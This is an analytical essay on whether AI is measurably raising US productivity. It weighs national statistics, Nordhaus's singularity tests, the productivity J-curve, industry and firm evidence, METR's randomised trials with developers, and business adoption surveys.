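The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a series that leaves out farms and runs one quarter further. It grew 2.3% a year in the latest business cycle, from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. In the final year of that period, it grew 2.4%.

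TFP gives less reason for optimism. The San Francisco Fed found that it had grown only modestly while labour productivity grew faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy. Growth in the sector has averaged 7.68% since 2010. The sector covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, and employs only 1.8% of workers.

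The information sector's output per worker is about four times the national average, so the sector produces roughly 7% of output at constant prices. If its growth was 6 points above normal, it added about 0.4 points to national growth. National growth was about 0.95 points above average, so the sector could explain a little under half of the improvement. Some of that may come from selling AI services and data-centre capacity rather than from AI making the sector's workers more productive.

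### How long a break takes to show

Quarterly productivity growth varies so much that a real change in its trend takes years to detect. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reports annualised rates of 4.1% and 4.9% for the second and third quarters of 2025. Growth then stayed below 2% for three quarters before returning to 4.9%. Those three quarters included the first two of 2026, at 0.8% and 1.4% (the 1.4% is from Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026)). These rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

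If each quarter's noise is independent, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 2/√n. A rise of d points must again be 2.8 standard errors to be detectable 80% of the time, so

n = (2.8 × 2 / d)².

| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3,136 | 784 |
| 0.5 points | 126 | 31 |
| 1 point | 32 | 8 |
| 2 points | 8 | 2 |
| 5 points | 2 | 0.5 |

The old average, for 2005–2022, comes from only 72 quarters and is therefore uncertain. The table leaves out this uncertainty, and including it raises the time needed to detect a one-point increase from 8 years to 14.

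Applied to the rise that has already happened, the same method does not establish a break. The difference between 2.5% growth over 14 quarters and 1.5% over 72 has a standard error of about 0.58 points. The one-point rise is 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. This result overstates the evidence for a break, because analysts chose early 2023 as the starting point after seeing growth pick up.

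This calculation is only a rough guide. Some errors cancel over time, since overestimating output in one quarter makes the next quarter's growth look too low. The effects of booms and recessions accumulate instead, because they push growth in the same direction for several quarters.

The San Francisco Fed reached a similar conclusion with a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy moves between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance of a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP.

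These low probabilities don't rule out a boom. When run on data only up to 1997, the model also left it unclear whether the high-growth period of the 1990s had begun. Labour productivity had started to grow faster than TFP around mid-1996, much as it has recently.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. He defined a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, and derived tests from two ways in which fast-improving computers might take over an economy.

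On the demand side, growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their money on products whose prices were falling quickly. If they spent a rising share on things that are hard to make more cheaply, such as handicrafts, industries with slow productivity growth would hold back the average. Nordhaus compared spending and prices for 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. Spending tended to shift slightly toward the slow industries, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a shift toward the fast industries would not have implied unlimited growth, because overall growth cannot exceed that of the fastest industry.

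The supply side could produce unlimited growth. Suppose each unit of capital becomes more effective at rate h. Output then grows at

α · (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) · (growth of labour).

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If it is above one, capital's share α rises toward 100% as capital improves. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, and each unit of capital produces more every year. Investing a constant fraction of output therefore makes capital grow ever faster. The growth rate grows exponentially, but output remains finite at every date.

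Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, capital that improved by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, and growth became explosive after about 70 years. An economy on such a path should show the signs in the table below. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of them with newer data, and the last column gives its results as of July 2026.

| Supply-side sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result |
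|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Not tracked |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Negative | Not tracked |

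Two of Nordhaus's six supply-side tests were positive, and both implied that a singularity was about a century or more away. In his simulation, growth reached 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. The share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would pass 80% around 2100.

The latest data barely change the date when capital's share would reach 80%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If everything else counts as capital income, capital's share is 47.3%, and at the same speed it would reach 80% in about 70 years. The record low may have little to do with AI. Haver Analytics adjusted labour's share for certain taxes and found a long decline between 2000 and 2022, but no AI-driven fall up to the first quarter of 2026.

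Stanford's full list has 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. Two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The lab grades each indicator by fitting a trend to data up to 2019 and simulating how far the indicator might drift by chance. A value in the top 20% of simulations counts as at least mild evidence, and one in the top 5% counts as strong.

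Six of the 12 indicators are in the top 20%, compared with about two expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the indicators move together. The lab also centres its simulations on each indicator's level in 2010, so a trend that merely continued after 2010 can count as evidence. Both strong results, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, continue long upward trends that began before generative AI.

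### Small gains or hidden gains

The national figures may be modest because AI's benefits are small or limited to certain tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* reports that two influential forecasts of AI's effect on TFP use the same formula but reach very different answers because their assumptions differ. A simple version of the formula multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the fraction of that work where using AI is worthwhile and by the average cost saving.

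If those numbers are 20%, 25% and 15%, the total gain is 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade. Doubling all three raises it to 6%, or about 0.6% a year. Published forecasts differ just as widely. BMO cites an assumption by the US Congressional Budget Office that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth, and an estimate by Anthropic that it could add 1.0 to 1.2 points to labour productivity growth. An effect of 0.1 points a year would never stand out from quarterly noise, so the lack of a visible break isn't evidence against it.

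The other explanation is the productivity J-curve, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed. To benefit from a major new technology, businesses have to retrain staff, reorganise work and build new systems. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first, then grows too fast when this uncounted investment starts to raise output.

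Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year, and their employer assigns ten of them to redesign the work. Measured output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls 10%. The following year the ten return to production, and the new methods raise output to 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28% that year, although the new methods make the workers only 15% more productive than they were before the redesign.

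The J-curve explanation requires a large rise in hidden investment. If ten workers do the redesign every year, measured productivity stays too low, but its growth is no longer affected. Hidden investment would have to rise by about 3% of national output to hide a one-point annual gain for three years. If businesses that use AI produce 40% of output, they would have to devote an extra 7.5% of their resources to it. That is possible during a major reorganisation, but it would be a lot for a business that has only bought some chatbot subscriptions.

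In an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, divides companies into three groups. Some have become less productive while they learn to use AI, most have not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% already get large gains. If this last group produces 10% of output, its productivity would have to grow 10 percentage points a year faster than before to raise national growth by one point. Furman expects labour productivity to grow about 2.5% a year, while some in Silicon Valley hope for 10%.

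Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that the gains of 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026. One would expect this if AI had done little, but also at the bottom of a J-curve, in which case TFP growth should later rise.

| Measure | If gains are small or limited to tasks | If a J-curve is hiding gains |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth when AI investment slows | Falls back toward 1.5% a year | Stays near 2.5% or rises |
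| TFP growth | Stays weak | Rises after a weak period |
| Businesses that reorganised early | Gain little over others | Pull ahead after a few years |
| Companies reporting higher profits from AI | About the same share | A rising share |

Brynjolfsson argued in February that the US was already entering the "harvest phase" of the curve, according to Fortune (2026). Two quarters of slow growth and one of very fast growth since then have done little to settle the question. A prediction of later gains also needs a deadline, because otherwise weak data could always be taken to mean that the harvest has not started. Judging by the 1990s, a few years of rising TFP would be convincing, but one good quarter is not.

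### Industries and firms

National figures can hide gains in the industries that use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a small group of industries accounted for most of the productivity pickup since late 2022. Industries that used AI more had faster productivity growth, but AI use explained little of the change in each industry's contribution to the national total.

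Syverson (2026), one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, compared industries' AI adoption in 2025 with the increase in their contribution to national productivity growth. He found a positive relationship but called the results mixed because he could not clearly rule out chance. Even a strong relationship would not prove that AI caused the increase, since industries that are good at using computers may adopt AI sooner and improve faster for other reasons.

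There is some evidence that AI affects productivity within industries. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds in its baseline model that AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that company executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. This is weaker evidence, because executives have good reason to tell investors that their AI spending is paying off.

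A company's output can rise by less than productivity on individual tasks, as Chen and Stratton found with coding. If coding takes a fifth of the time needed to release a product and AI doubles coding speed, the whole process becomes only 11% faster. If the next stage, such as testing, is already at full capacity, the company may not release anything sooner.

AI can also grow very quickly while still being too small to affect the national figures. At October's annualised rate, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic equals only about 0.4% of US output, and some of their customers are abroad. The researchers at AI labs who report large uplifts are too few to have much direct effect on national output per hour.

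### METR's trials with developers

Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure AI's effect on a task without waiting for national statistics. In early 2025, METR asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

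| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time lets a developer finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. The returning developers appear to have gone from a slowdown to a substantial speed-up, but the interval for their later result includes zero and slightly overlaps the earlier interval.

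METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

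Withholding tasks from a trial can change its result substantially. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is 21.5%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks with large savings, the average saving in the trial is only about 12%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this pattern in METR's data. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This comparison can't measure the savings on tasks that nobody submitted.

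METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also had trouble measuring time because some developers did other work while an AI agent ran. If an agent takes an hour but needs only ten minutes of attention, a developer who records the full hour may report no saving despite having 50 minutes free for other work.

The trials support the idea that AI's effect on developers improved during 2025, but they don't show by how much. They also cover only experienced open-source developers and tools that are now about a year old. METR is considering assigning developers a fixed set of tasks, which would prevent them from withholding the ones where AI helps most. But those tasks would be less like the developers' normal work.

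### How many businesses use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The survey question changed in November 2025, which may explain why the official series seems to jump suddenly late that year. Fleming explains that the survey originally asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function, including accounting and marketing.

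| Date | Question | Businesses using AI | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% | −3.3 |
| October 2024 | Producing goods or services | 6% | −2.8 |
| October 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% | −2.2 |
| April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% | −1.4 |
| Reported in December 2026 | Any business function | About 25% | −1.1 |

Joining the two series would make adoption appear to double in six months. Within each series, the logit of adoption rises by about half a unit a year, with no clear acceleration. At that pace, adoption would reach 50% around the beginning of 2029. Adoption has followed an ordinary S-curve so far, though the second series is short and its latest figure is rounded.

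A business counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or one employee occasionally asks a chatbot to write an email. Fleming cites a study of S&P 500 companies which found that half of the technology companies had deeply integrated AI into their processes in 2025, compared with less than 6% of the others. Another 48% of the non-technology companies had an advanced pilot project. The J-curve depends on many of those pilots turning into regular use.

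Profits show little sign of that yet. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The survey counts a tiny effect the same as a large one, so companies that already benefited could have gained much more without changing this share. But if the J-curve is right and businesses are starting to recover their early investments, the share should rise in the next few surveys.
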